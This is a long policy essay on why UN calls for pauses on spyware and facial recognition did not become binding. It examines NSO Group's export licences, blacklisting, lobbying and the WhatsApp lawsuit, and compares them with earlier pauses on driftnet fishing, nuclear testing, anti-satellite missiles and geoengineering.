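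These are good arguments against putting a detailed test in a UN report, but they do not explain why the call lacked an assessor, a date and a default for systems not yet assessed. Bachelet could have asked each state to name an independent body within a year and to keep high-risk systems switched off until that body had approved them. This would have covered future technology and let each country keep its own procedures.

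Defenders also say that any agreement requires vague wording. This is true of resolutions, which diplomats negotiate line by line. Even in the European Parliament, PEGA committee chair Jeroen Lenaers presented requirements for governments as an alternative to "banning spyware", according to the Parliament's *Spyware*. But the need for agreement does not explain the wording of the UN calls themselves, because Kaye and Bachelet could make their recommendations as specific as they liked without any government's consent. They may have expected governments to reject anything stricter, or they may have followed the usual style of UN reports.

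### Cause or symptom

The vagueness may also be a result of governments' unwillingness to be bound. The 2025 draft resolution on human rights defenders supports this reading. Bachelet's 2021 report contained three conditions for lifting a pause, and the resolution's sponsors used the one about adequate safeguards, which a government can declare it has met. They left out the two stricter ones, the biometric test of accuracy and discrimination and paragraph 45's demand that use of the technology "cannot violate human rights". They may have had innocent reasons for this. The clause also covered spyware, for which an accuracy test makes little sense, and no technology could meet paragraph 45 literally.

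The PEGA inquiry is better evidence. Its conditions were specific, and governments questioned the Parliament's authority more than the meaning of the conditions. Sophie in 't Veld, who led the committee's work on the report, told Rijtano that national governments had refused to cooperate even during the inquiry, saying that spyware was a matter of national security and none of the Parliament's business. This suggests that clearer wording in the UN calls would have met a similar response.

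If vagueness were the main obstacle, governments should have followed the clearest parts of the calls. The best test is Bachelet's request about remote biometric recognition in public. The EU later restricted live facial recognition by police, with exceptions, so the clearest request also came closest to becoming law. But Bachelet deserves little credit, because the Commission had proposed the restriction in April 2021, five months before the report, and OHCHR cited that proposal in a footnote.

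## What surveillance companies and their home states stand to lose

Companies that sell surveillance technology would lose revenue during a pause. They can try to keep a pause from binding them by lobbying against it, moving to a country with looser rules, or selling to governments that value them enough to protect them. NSO Group spent millions of dollars on lobbying in Washington and got very little for it. Its government customers and a home government that benefited from its exports have probably done more to keep it in business.

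### Size and structure of the market

Nobody has reliable figures for spyware sales, because most vendors are private companies and most of their customers are secret. In April 2022 The New Yorker reported that the commercial spyware industry was worth an estimated $12 billion. Press reports had used the same figure since 2019, so it was probably not a new estimate. It may also cover much more than programs like Pegasus. NSO, the best-known vendor, reportedly earned about $243 million in 2020, or about 2% of that figure.

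Surveillance companies are somewhat easier to count than their revenue. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024), a project of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traces links between 435 entities in 42 countries. Only 49 are vendors, and the rest include investors, suppliers, holding companies and individuals. A vendor can have its programmers in one country, its holding company in another and its investors in a third, so it is not always clear which government could order it to stop.

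Estimates of the facial recognition market come from firms that sell market research and seldom publish their methods. MarketsandMarkets put the market at $3.2 billion in 2019, while Grand View Research put it at about $3.9 billion in 2020 and $5.2 billion in 2022. These totals include software that unlocks phones and checks passports, so they don't measure how much vendors would lose if police stopped using the technology in public spaces.

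### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. It is not a treaty, but its members adopt lists by consensus and then write them into their own laws, so non-binding lists fairly routinely become binding national law.

In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", which they defined as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections and that either takes or changes data or makes a program carry out instructions from outside. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the "technology" (technical know-how) for developing it, but not the software itself.

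Security researchers objected mainly to the control on know-how. They often prove that a program has a flaw by writing code that exploits it, and this code can easily fit the definition. If an American researcher emailed the details to a software company in Germany, that would be an export, and the flaw might stay unfixed while officials considered the licence application. When the US Department of Commerce proposed its version of the rules in 2015, Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences to keep sharing such information.

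The United States reopened negotiations with the other members. In December 2017, the members exempted know-how shared to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks, and narrowed the controls on software. The Department of Commerce issued its own revised rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision. Much of the resistance came not from spyware vendors but from researchers and large technology companies whose work the controls had unintentionally covered.

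Even under well-drafted licensing rules, a licensing office considers each sale separately and may approve all of them, so licensing is not a pause. Italy, for example, gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general licence to export to many countries. After leaked emails revealed clients such as Sudan and Ethiopia, Italy withdrew that licence in 2016 and made the company apply for each sale outside the EU. Hacking Team could still export with permission, and it needed no export licence to sell to Italian police.

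### Israel's licences and its diplomacy

Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its export control lists. Israel's defence ministry must approve exports of NSO's Pegasus, so the government can block sales to foreign customers or offer them access.

Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in The New York Times Magazine in January 2022 that Mexico and Panama had shifted towards Israel in important UN votes after obtaining Pegasus. The timing does not prove that the spyware caused the shift, and Benjamin Netanyahu, who was prime minister for most of the period, denied offering such systems in exchange for political favours.

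Their account of Saudi Arabia is more direct. In 2020 Israel's defence ministry declined to renew the Saudi licence for Pegasus because of abuses. NSO could then no longer maintain the system, which began to fail. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called Netanyahu, whose office told the ministry to solve the problem.

The Saudi case also suggests that a pause on sales and transfers could affect even governments that already own Pegasus. They might lose it fairly quickly if the pause also stopped the vendor, NSO, from providing maintenance. Amnesty International, which has analysed NSO's internal documents, told Starks that the company runs the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus and has to work closely with each customer to keep it running (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*).

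In November 2021 Israel cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* (Orbach, 2021) reports that the new list also left out Mexico and Morocco. According to MediaNama, the defense ministry would not explain its policy in detail but said it allowed exports only for fighting crime and terrorism.

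The shorter list still included some countries with Pegasus scandals. The Hacker News (2021) printed all 37 names, which include India and Spain but not Poland, Hungary or Serbia. Globes' *NSO appoints ex-US Ambassador David Friedman as chair* says that Israel excluded India, which does not match the published list.

*Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Citizen Lab confirmed a Pegasus infection on a Serbian activist's phone, its first forensic confirmation of the year. This does not prove that Israel broke its own rule, because the customer may have been a government other than Serbia's or had an older contract, or the ministry may have changed the list since 2021.

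The restrictions hurt Israel. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, says the ministry tightened them at the request of the United States, and that they reduced NSO's sales and led competitors such as Candiru and QuaDream to sell their assets or close. It also says they slowed the development of new intelligence software and left Western and pro-Western militaries less informed during the war in Israel. That last claim suits the industry's interests and is hard to check, but it helps explain why a home government would not want to extend the restrictions to every customer.

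### The US Entity List

On 3 November 2021 the United States put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) cites evidence that they had supplied foreign governments with spyware used against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. Anyone supplying a listed company with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the department refuses by default.

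The listing therefore restricts only what NSO can buy. It does not stop Saudi Arabia from using Pegasus or Israel from licensing sales to a new customer. It still posed a serious financial threat to the company, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University. Lenders and customers had to consider whether a blacklisted supplier would survive.

NSO responded with a lobbying campaign. Panagiotopoulos calculates in *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump* (2026) that the company paid at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024, and counts more than 15 lobbying, law and public relations firms that it has reportedly hired since 2018. NSO's lobbyists met eight times with Representative Pete Sessions of Texas and his team over about six months in 2024, partly to discuss the blacklisting, according to The Intercept (2024).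 After the Hamas attack of October 2023, NSO's lawyers asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken for an urgent meeting, arguing that the war showed the need for its technology.

None of this got NSO off the list. The Biden administration restricted spyware further, and in May 2025 officials at Donald Trump's National Security Council refused to meet NSO's lobbyists. Panagiotopoulos cites a Haaretz report that direct approaches by Netanyahu's office also failed. In June 2026, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (The Straits Times, 2026) still described the company as blacklisted.

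Other vendors have lobbied too, and the public record covers only part of it. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that Paragon spent at least $380,000 on US lobbying between 2023 and 2025. Intellexa, the maker of Predator, used a former coordinator of Germany's intelligence services to approach German agencies. Many of these lobbyists register under a US law that does not require them to disclose individual meetings, so successful lobbying may be harder to see than NSO's failures.

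### The WhatsApp case

In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp, owned by Meta, sued that October. In December 2024 federal judge Phyllis Hamilton of the Northern District of California found that NSO had broken US and Californian computer crime laws and its contract with WhatsApp. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages.

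That October, Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensatory damages. Dawn's *Israeli firm barred from installing spyware on WhatsApp* (2025) quotes her explanation that courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance to conclude that NSO's conduct was "particularly egregious".

The injunction Hamilton granted at the same time threatened NSO more than the damages did. It forbids the company from developing, selling or using any technology that interacts with WhatsApp without permission, and orders it to destroy the code it already has. It is a ban rather than a moratorium, but it covers only one company and one app. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025) excludes NSO's foreign government customers because WhatsApp had not sued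 them, and Meta's other platforms because the evidence concerned only WhatsApp.

NSO argued that the injunction would "force NSO out of business". Pegasus accounted for all of its sales in 2025, according to a court filing quoted in *Meta alleges NSO violated spyware injunction with new WhatsApp attacks*. According to The Record's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp*, NSO warned of "potentially existential injuries", but Judge Hamilton refused in December 2025 to suspend the injunction during its appeal. NSO was still contesting the case ten months later, so the warning was at least premature. In May 2026 eleven civil society groups filed a brief supporting the injunction, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ 2026).

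WhatsApp has struggled to enforce the injunction. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that the company had created 23 new accounts and sent malicious links. Hamilton refused on 16 October. Rijo (2026) emphasises in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* that the judge found only that WhatsApp had not proved a violation, not that NSO had complied. WhatsApp's evidence was a statement from one Meta investigator, who said the accounts matched signatures of earlier NSO activity but did not disclose most of those signatures.

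WhatsApp feared that disclosing its detection methods would help spyware makers evade detection. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Apple had dropped its case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity". A possible compromise is to let a court-appointed expert examine the methods in private.

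States trying to verify a pause on spyware would face the same difficulty as well as the one Coe and Vaynman describe, because the party looking for violations can also have secrets to protect.

| Measure | What it restricted | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's shorter export list, November 2021 | Sales to 65 countries that had been on the list | Sales to 37 countries, including India and Spain |
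| US Entity List, November 2021 | NSO's purchases of US goods, software and technology | NSO's sales of Pegasus |
| WhatsApp injunction, October 2025 | NSO's use of WhatsApp | Other apps and NSO's foreign government customers |

Together, these measures probably restrained NSO more than the UN's calls did. They had legal force, and a single government or court could impose each one without other states' agreement. But they mostly applied to particular companies, so a customer who could no longer get Pegasus could look for another vendor.

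### Moving abroad and finding new owners

Companies can also respond to stricter rules by moving. Tal Dilian, who founded Intellexa, ran a surveillance business in Cyprus until a 2019 police investigation into a van full of interception equipment, then built up operations in Greece. In December 2022 the Greek government acknowledged that it had licensed exports of Predator spyware to Madagascar. Cyprus and Greece apply the same EU export regulation, so common rules may not stop a company from moving to a country where officials apply them more leniently.

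Moving is not always easy, though. Globes' account of firms that closed or sold their assets suggests that some could not escape Israel's restrictions. Others found buyers in the United States, which had blacklisted them. In April 2025 the US firm Integrity Partners bought Candiru for $30 million, which the Israeli newspaper Calcalist described as a way to "bypass US sanctions". Candiru was still on the Entity List a year later.

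In October 2025 American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds bought NSO. They put in several tens of millions of dollars and erased debts of $600 million, according to Globes. In November NSO appointed David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as chairman. Friedman said he would use his ties to the administration to win American police agencies as customers. The Entity List applies only to foreign companies, so Panagiotopoulos suggests that NSO might escape it by becoming American. But according to SC Media, a company spokesperson told TechCrunch that NSO's headquarters remain in Israel under the defence ministry's supervision.

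### The case for lawful use

NSO says its customers need Pegasus to investigate criminals and terrorists who use encrypted messages, and some evidence supports this. Bergman and Mazzetti reported that Mexico used Pegasus to help capture the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, and that European investigators used it to break up a child abuse ring with suspects in more than 40 countries. A pause on use would have taken Pegasus away from those investigators too.

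NSO had trouble proving such uses in court. Its expert witness, Joshua Minkler, had experience with criminal investigations in Indiana but had never seen Pegasus used, and he knew of its successes only from public sources such as newspaper articles. Hamilton refused to consider press reports of either successes or abuses.

John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab replies to the industry that powerful spyware creates an "unbearable temptation for abuse". Both positions can be true, because the same agency can use Pegasus against a kidnapper one week and an opposition politician the next. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can prevent the spying on politicians without also stopping the pursuit of kidnappers.

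NSO says it can limit abuse of its spyware by choosing trustworthy customers and ending contracts when it learns of abuses. It also says it does not know whom its customers target. If that is true, it depends on victims, journalists or the customers themselves to tell it about abuses. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that NSO's January 2026 transparency report omitted the number of customers it had rejected, investigated, suspended or dropped, which earlier reports had given.

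The dispute over NSO's access sharpened in December 2026, when Polish prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus. Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO had "full access" to what the previous government collected. NSO has long denied having such access and did not respond to requests for comment on the allegation. If Tusk is right, the company could have noticed the abuse much earlier, and Poland's secrets were open to a foreign supplier. Either would be a reason for stricter limits, though not necessarily for a pause on all spyware.

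### Government customers as protectors

The spyware industry's revenue alone cannot explain why no pause became binding. Philip Morris International, a single cigarette company, had revenue of about $38 billion in 2024, roughly three times the highly uncertain estimate for the whole spyware industry, yet states adopted a binding tobacco treaty, which came into force in 2005. NSO's spending on lobbying in Washington was also modest, at roughly $1.5 million a year, compared with more than $4 billion a year for all federal lobbying.

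The industry has done better where governments wanted its products. Saudi Arabia got its licence back because its crown prince could call Israel's prime minister. ICE's contract with Paragon resumed after the US administration changed. According to Responsible Statecraft (2022), Scott-Railton told a congressional committee in 2022 that US government business was the "golden prize" for many spyware companies, and that investors would keep supporting them as long as winning it remained possible.

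The United States put Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, some with facial recognition, on the Entity List in October 2019, two years before it added NSO. Hikvision's annual revenue still grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to more than 92 billion in 2024. It had a huge home market and a government that remained a committed customer, while NSO depended on exports that Israel restricted under American pressure. Cameras are also easier to sell to private buyers than spyware, so government support explains only part of why Hikvision fared better.

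The companies' losses therefore explain less about why the calls stay non-binding than governments' wish to keep the technology does. Vendors can make a pause harder to adopt and enforce, but when the United States blacklisted NSO, neither the company's lobbyists nor its home government could reverse the decision. Some vendors have also held back voluntarily. In 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or suspended facial recognition sales to US police without any law requiring it, although police contracts were a small part of their business.

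## Non-binding pauses that most states followed

Governments sometimes stop an activity even though no law requires it. In late 1991 Japan, South Korea and Taiwan agreed to give up fishing with giant driftnets on the high seas, after the General Assembly asked for a moratorium and the United States threatened their fish exports. The major nuclear powers have not openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1996, although the treaty that bans testing is still not in force. A call for a pause can therefore work without being binding. But the driftnet pause needed American pressure, and most states gave up very little by following some of the other pauses.

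### The driftnet resolutions

A driftnet hangs in the water like a curtain and catches whatever swims into it. *The Convention for the Prohibition of Fishing with Long Driftnets* (Hewison, 1993) reports that crews on the high seas joined nets into lines that were typically 40 kilometres long. Besides tuna and squid, the nets killed dolphins, seabirds and turtles. The Japanese and Taiwanese driftnet fleets in the South Pacific almost doubled in the 1988–89 season and tripled in the next.

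Pacific island states, which depended on tuna, responded first. Their leaders publicly opposed driftnets in July 1989, and by November they had negotiated a regional treaty. Japan and Taiwan said they needed several years of research before they could support a ban, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Drift-Net Fishing to Be Banned in S. Pacific*.

In December 1989 the UN General Assembly recommended moratoriums on all large-scale driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992 (resolution 44/225). It allowed an exception for any region where states took "effective conservation and management measures" based on a statistically sound analysis. The states with an interest in that region's fish had to do the analysis jointly.

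"Effective" measures are about as vague as the "adequate safeguards" in Bachelet's 2021 call. But the Assembly also set a date and said who should do the analysis. If the fishing states and their critics could not agree on an analysis, the moratorium would apply by default, so the burden of proof was on the states that wanted to keep fishing.

In 1990, observers covered about a tenth of Japan's driftnet fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Argue Against Ban on Drift Nets* reports US government figures showing that those ships killed 1,758 whales and dolphins, 30,464 seabirds and 81,956 blue sharks. If the observed ships were typical, the whole fleet killed more than 17,000 whales and dolphins that year. The Japanese industry replied that the fishery could be managed, for instance by setting nets below the surface to spare birds, and that more studies were needed.

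Japan's government took a similar position. On 11 October 1991 the United Nations circulated a draft resolution from Japan that reaffirmed the 1989 framework. It asked UN agencies to study "all aspects" of driftnet fishing and the Secretary-General to write another report. The Human Rights Council has responded to calls for a moratorium on surveillance technology in much the same way.

Six weeks later Japan gave up this position. Its cabinet approved a moratorium on 26 November, the day after a compromise with the United States at the UN, according to International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Environmentalists Finally Hook Japan to End the Use of Drift Net Fishing* (1991). On 20 December the UN General Assembly (1991) adopted resolution 46/215 by consensus. The resolution called on everyone to halve their driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992 and to implement a full moratorium on the high seas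 by the end of that year.

Resolution 46/215 set the final date six months later than the 1989 resolution had, probably as a concession to Japan. In return, it dropped the exception. Its preamble says the evidence had not shown that the damage "can be fully prevented". That standard is almost as strict as the one in paragraph 45 of Bachelet's report, since hardly any fishing method avoids all unwanted catch. It caused less trouble because the Assembly used it as a reason to start the pause, not as a test for ending it. The resolution has no condition for lifting its "moratorium", which in practice makes it closer to a ban.

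Even this resolution does not say how long a net must be to count as large-scale. The European Community and the South Pacific states both settled on 2.5 kilometres.

### Why the fishing states gave way

Japan had between 400 and 600 driftnet boats, depending on the Los Angeles Times story, and the industry estimated that a ban would cost fishermen and squid processors $770 million a year. South Korea's fleet was older. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Korea Pressed to Ban Drift Nets* (1991) reported that, after Japan's announcement, a Korean diplomat said his country's boats could be converted only to hauling garbage.

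The General Assembly could not punish any of them, but the United States could. Under the Pelly Amendment, a US law, the president may ban fish imports from a country once the Secretary of Commerce certifies that the country has undermined a conservation agreement. The secretary certified South Korea and Taiwan on 13 August 1991 because their boats had broken agreements with the United States on where they could fish. The certification was not based on the UN resolution.

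On 18 October 1991, President George H.W. Bush told Congress that he would defer sanctions for 90 days (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). By then, South Korea had recalled the offending boats and penalised the masters and owners of 14 of them, and Taiwan had promised in writing to end driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992. The 90 days ran until January, so the threat of sanctions remained while the General Assembly negotiated resolution 46/215.

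Taiwan's promise is the best evidence that American pressure mattered more than the UN's authority. Taiwan has not had a UN seat since 1971, so it could not vote on the resolutions and had no Charter obligations, but it exported fish to the United States.

Washington had less direct leverage over Japan, which it had not certified. But in August 1991, the US Senate passed a bill to ban marine imports from countries that kept using driftnets after June 1992. The Japanese Fisheries Association threatened to retaliate, according to International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Controversy over Enforcement of Drift-Net Rules* (1991). An import ban could have covered fish caught without driftnets, so the rest of Japan's fishing industry had a reason to want the dispute to end.

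The timing does not prove that sanctions changed Japan's policy. Japan had already suspended driftnet fishing in the South Pacific for the 1990–91 season, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan to Suspend Drift-Net Fishing in '90-'91 Season*, and it faced pressure from Pacific governments and environmental groups. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Alaskans Hail Japan's Pledge to Stop Drift-Net Fishing*, an advocate for Native Alaskans credits a lobbying trip to New York with the final push. Her account also shows that the United States had its own interest in ending driftnet fishing, because Alaskan communities believed the nets were taking their salmon.

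In November 1992, eight weeks before the deadline, the U.S. Congress wrote the threat into law with the *High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act*. The act closes American ports to driftnet vessels and provides for sanctions on their home countries. Under the U.S. Code, the sanctions last until the Secretary of Commerce certifies that the country has stopped. The act thus added a penalty and an official to judge compliance, both of which the UN resolution lacked.

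### Compliance after 1992

In the Pacific, the three main fishing powers largely kept their promises. South Korea issued rules in March 1992 to halve its driftnet fishing. Two years after the resolution's deadline, the Assembly noted "substantial progress", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing*. The United Nations' *Oceans and the law of the sea* (1997) adds that no state or environmental group had reported large-scale driftnet fishing on the Atlantic high seas.

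Reports of this kind can miss violations, since the UN's food agency said few governments answered its questionnaires about their fleets. But driftnets are easy to look for. A patrol aircraft can spot a fishing boat, and an inspector who boards it can measure the net without exposing state secrets. Canada has flown patrols over the North Pacific since 1993.

The worst violations occurred where the rule was binding. A European Community regulation limited driftnets to 2.5 kilometres from June 1992, but Italian boats in the Mediterranean widely ignored it. In 1996 Italian officials inspected 486 vessels, found 93 breaking the rules, and seized more than 133 kilometres of illegal net. Most of the boats came from southern Italy, where other jobs were scarce.

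In 1996, after environmental groups won a case in the US Court of International Trade, the American government identified Italy as a driftnetting country under the 1992 act. In 1997, Italy and the European Community agreed to jointly fund a plan to convert or scrap 676 vessels. The UN report puts the total cost at about $235 million, or roughly $350,000 a boat. From 2002, the EU banned driftnets of any length for tuna and swordfish.

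A weakly enforced binding rule in the Mediterranean therefore did worse than a non-binding rule in the Pacific that was backed by trade threats. The comparison is imperfect, because a few large fleets are easier to police than hundreds of small boats. But it still counts against the idea that the UN's calls on surveillance would have worked if they had been binding.

### Nuclear testing without a treaty in force

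The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including China and the United States, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Almost every other state has joined, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant counted 179 ratifications in September 2026.

The pause has some legal force. An older treaty bars the United States, Russia and many others from testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. States that have signed the 1996 treaty must also avoid defeating its purpose before it enters into force, though lawyers disagree about how long that duty can last. The Security Council has also ordered North Korea to stop testing. But the major powers' halt to underground tests depends mostly on voluntary moratoriums from the 1990s.

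These states had security reasons both to test and to stop. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, and its laboratories now rely on computer simulations and on experiments that do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025), if the United States resumed full tests, other states would follow and get a chance to catch up. France and China stopped only in 1996, after each finished a final series of tests. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then declared their own moratoriums. North Korea is the only state to have tested openly this century.

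In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people thought Trump meant missiles. Days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

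Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both denied (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In early 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, who heads a group that campaigns for the treaty, said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from the treaty's monitoring network and other seismic stations were inconclusive. The United States had not resumed explosive testing as of that October speech.

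The dispute is hard to settle because on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, although its monitoring network already operates. A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock that reaches the surrounding rock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect muffled tests.

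Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration has also been pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Such visits involve the same trade-off between transparency and security as spyware inspections. Detecting large nuclear tests mostly avoids this trade-off, because seismic stations can do it from abroad.

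### The pledge on anti-satellite missiles

In November 2021 a Russian missile destroyed an old Russian satellite. The impact produced more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of missiles fired directly at satellites.

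In December 2022 the General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41, which called on all states to commit not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. These three countries and the United States are the only ones to have destroyed a satellite with such a missile. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including every EU member, Britain, Japan and South Korea.

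The pledge is precise but narrow. A state that makes it can still own anti-satellite missiles, fire them at an empty point in space, jam satellites or attack them with other spacecraft. Russia and China object that this leaves American military programmes almost untouched, and they prefer a treaty against placing weapons in space. They have a point that the United States gave up little. It had already destroyed a satellite with a missile defence interceptor in 2008, and it operates more satellites than anyone else, so it gains the most from less debris in orbit.

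No state is known to have carried out a destructive test in the two and a half years after the resolution. This is weak evidence of restraint, because such tests were already rare. There were four between 2007 and 2021, or about one every four years. If tests occurred at random at that rate, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing none in two and a half years, even without a pledge.

### The decision on geoengineering

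Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, such as spraying particles that reflect sunlight or adding iron to the sea so that plankton absorb more carbon dioxide. In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which include nearly every state but not the United States, invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place. The pause is to last until geoengineering has an "adequate scientific basis" and its risks have been appropriately considered. Small experiments in a controlled setting are exempt.

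This is the closest of the four to the UN's calls on surveillance. The parties used one of the mildest verbs available, set no date, and did not say who decides when the science is adequate.

The best-known departures came from private groups. In 2012 a company working with a Haida village in western Canada put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. Canada, a party to the convention, opened an investigation. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico. Such a small amount probably could not affect biodiversity, but in January 2023 Mexico's government announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments and referred to the 2010 moratorium. The company continued its launches in the United States.

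Mexico's response is a modest success for soft law, since its government used a non-binding text to justify a domestic rule. No government that seriously wanted to cool the planet has yet tested the pause.

### Testing the four explanations

| Pause | Enforcement mandate | Security interest | Clear condition | Industry stake | What induced states to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driftnets, 1991 | None at the UN; the US could restrict imports and port access | Negligible | Yes, two dates and a 50% cut, but no net length | High | Threat of US sanctions; pressure from Pacific states and campaigners; later, compensation in Italy |
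| Nuclear tests, since the 1990s | None for the major powers | Very high | Mostly; very small explosions are hard to detect | Low; weapons laboratories got other work | Fear of rivals' tests; simulations; foreign monitoring |
| Anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | None | High | Yes | Satellite operators gain from the pause | Less debris; little cost to most states that joined |
| Geoengineering, 2010 | None | Low | No | Low in 2010 | Few governments wanted to do it |

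Most states followed these pauses even though the bodies that asked for them could not enforce them. In the driftnet case, the United States, a large importer, enforced the pause by threatening Taiwan's fish exports. It could do so because it did not need driftnets itself. It is hard to see who could do the same for surveillance technology, because many of the governments that could punish a spyware vendor also buy spyware.

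The security explanation needs a qualification, because states with a strong security interest in a technology can still pause it if restraint is mutual and visible. Nuclear weapons matter more to the states that have them than spyware does, yet those states have paused testing for decades. Each gains when its rivals do not test, and each can detect all but the smallest explosions from abroad. Neither is true of domestic surveillance.

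Clear conditions seem to help persuade states to follow a pause, but don't seem essential. Japan had much less room to argue under the clearer 1991 resolution than under the 1989 one, but American pressure increased over the same months, so the two effects can't be separated. Most states have followed the geoengineering decision even though it is vague.

The driftnet pause happened even though industry losses were largest in that case. Governments supported their fishing companies until the governments had more to lose from American sanctions than from angry fishermen.

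### Would states have stopped anyway?

The main objection to all this evidence comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They were replying to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their international agreements with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues accept the finding but not the conclusion. States choose which agreements to make, so they may comply often because they mainly promise things they would have done anyway.

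Their analogy is a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras that rehearse little make no more mistakes than others and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that those orchestras chose easier music.

To measure the difficulty of an agreement, Downs and colleagues use its "depth", the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually offers a larger reward for cheating, so it needs a larger punishment. A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a state gains *g* by cheating once and then loses *L* in each of *n* years of punishment, and that it values each year's losses at 95% of the previous year's. Cheating does not pay if

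*g* ≤ *L* × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

Two years of punishment deter a gain of up to about 1.85 times *L*. Permanent punishment deters a gain of up to 19 times *L*, and deterring a larger gain requires a larger *L*. In the paper's own model of a trade agreement, two periods of punishment can support a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

Downs and colleagues wrote about treaties, but their objection is at least as serious for non-binding pauses. A government can vote for a resolution knowing that it may ignore the resolution later, so its vote is even weaker evidence of what it is willing to give up.

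The geoengineering pause fails this test. No government was preparing to alter the climate on a large scale in 2010, so there was almost nothing to stop. The anti-satellite pledge mostly fails it too. Most states that joined had no anti-satellite missiles, the United States had little need for another missile test, and the three other countries that had tested these missiles did not join.

The objection applies only partly to the moratorium on nuclear testing. The major powers had tested for decades, so stopping was a large change in their behaviour. But the Cold War had ended, and several of them stopped only when they had the data they wanted. The moratorium probably restrains China the most, because it has carried out far fewer tests than the United States or Russia and is expanding its arsenal. If the American allegation about 2020 is true, China has cheated, but only on a scale small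 enough to deny. Being limited to such small tests would still constrain China, since a weapons designer can learn more from a full-scale test.

The driftnet moratorium holds up best against the objection that states follow only pauses that require little of them. Japan was sending out hundreds of driftnet boats, expected heavy losses, and was still asking for more research six weeks before it gave in. The resolution required little of most states that joined the consensus, since they had no driftnet fleets, but it required a lot of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

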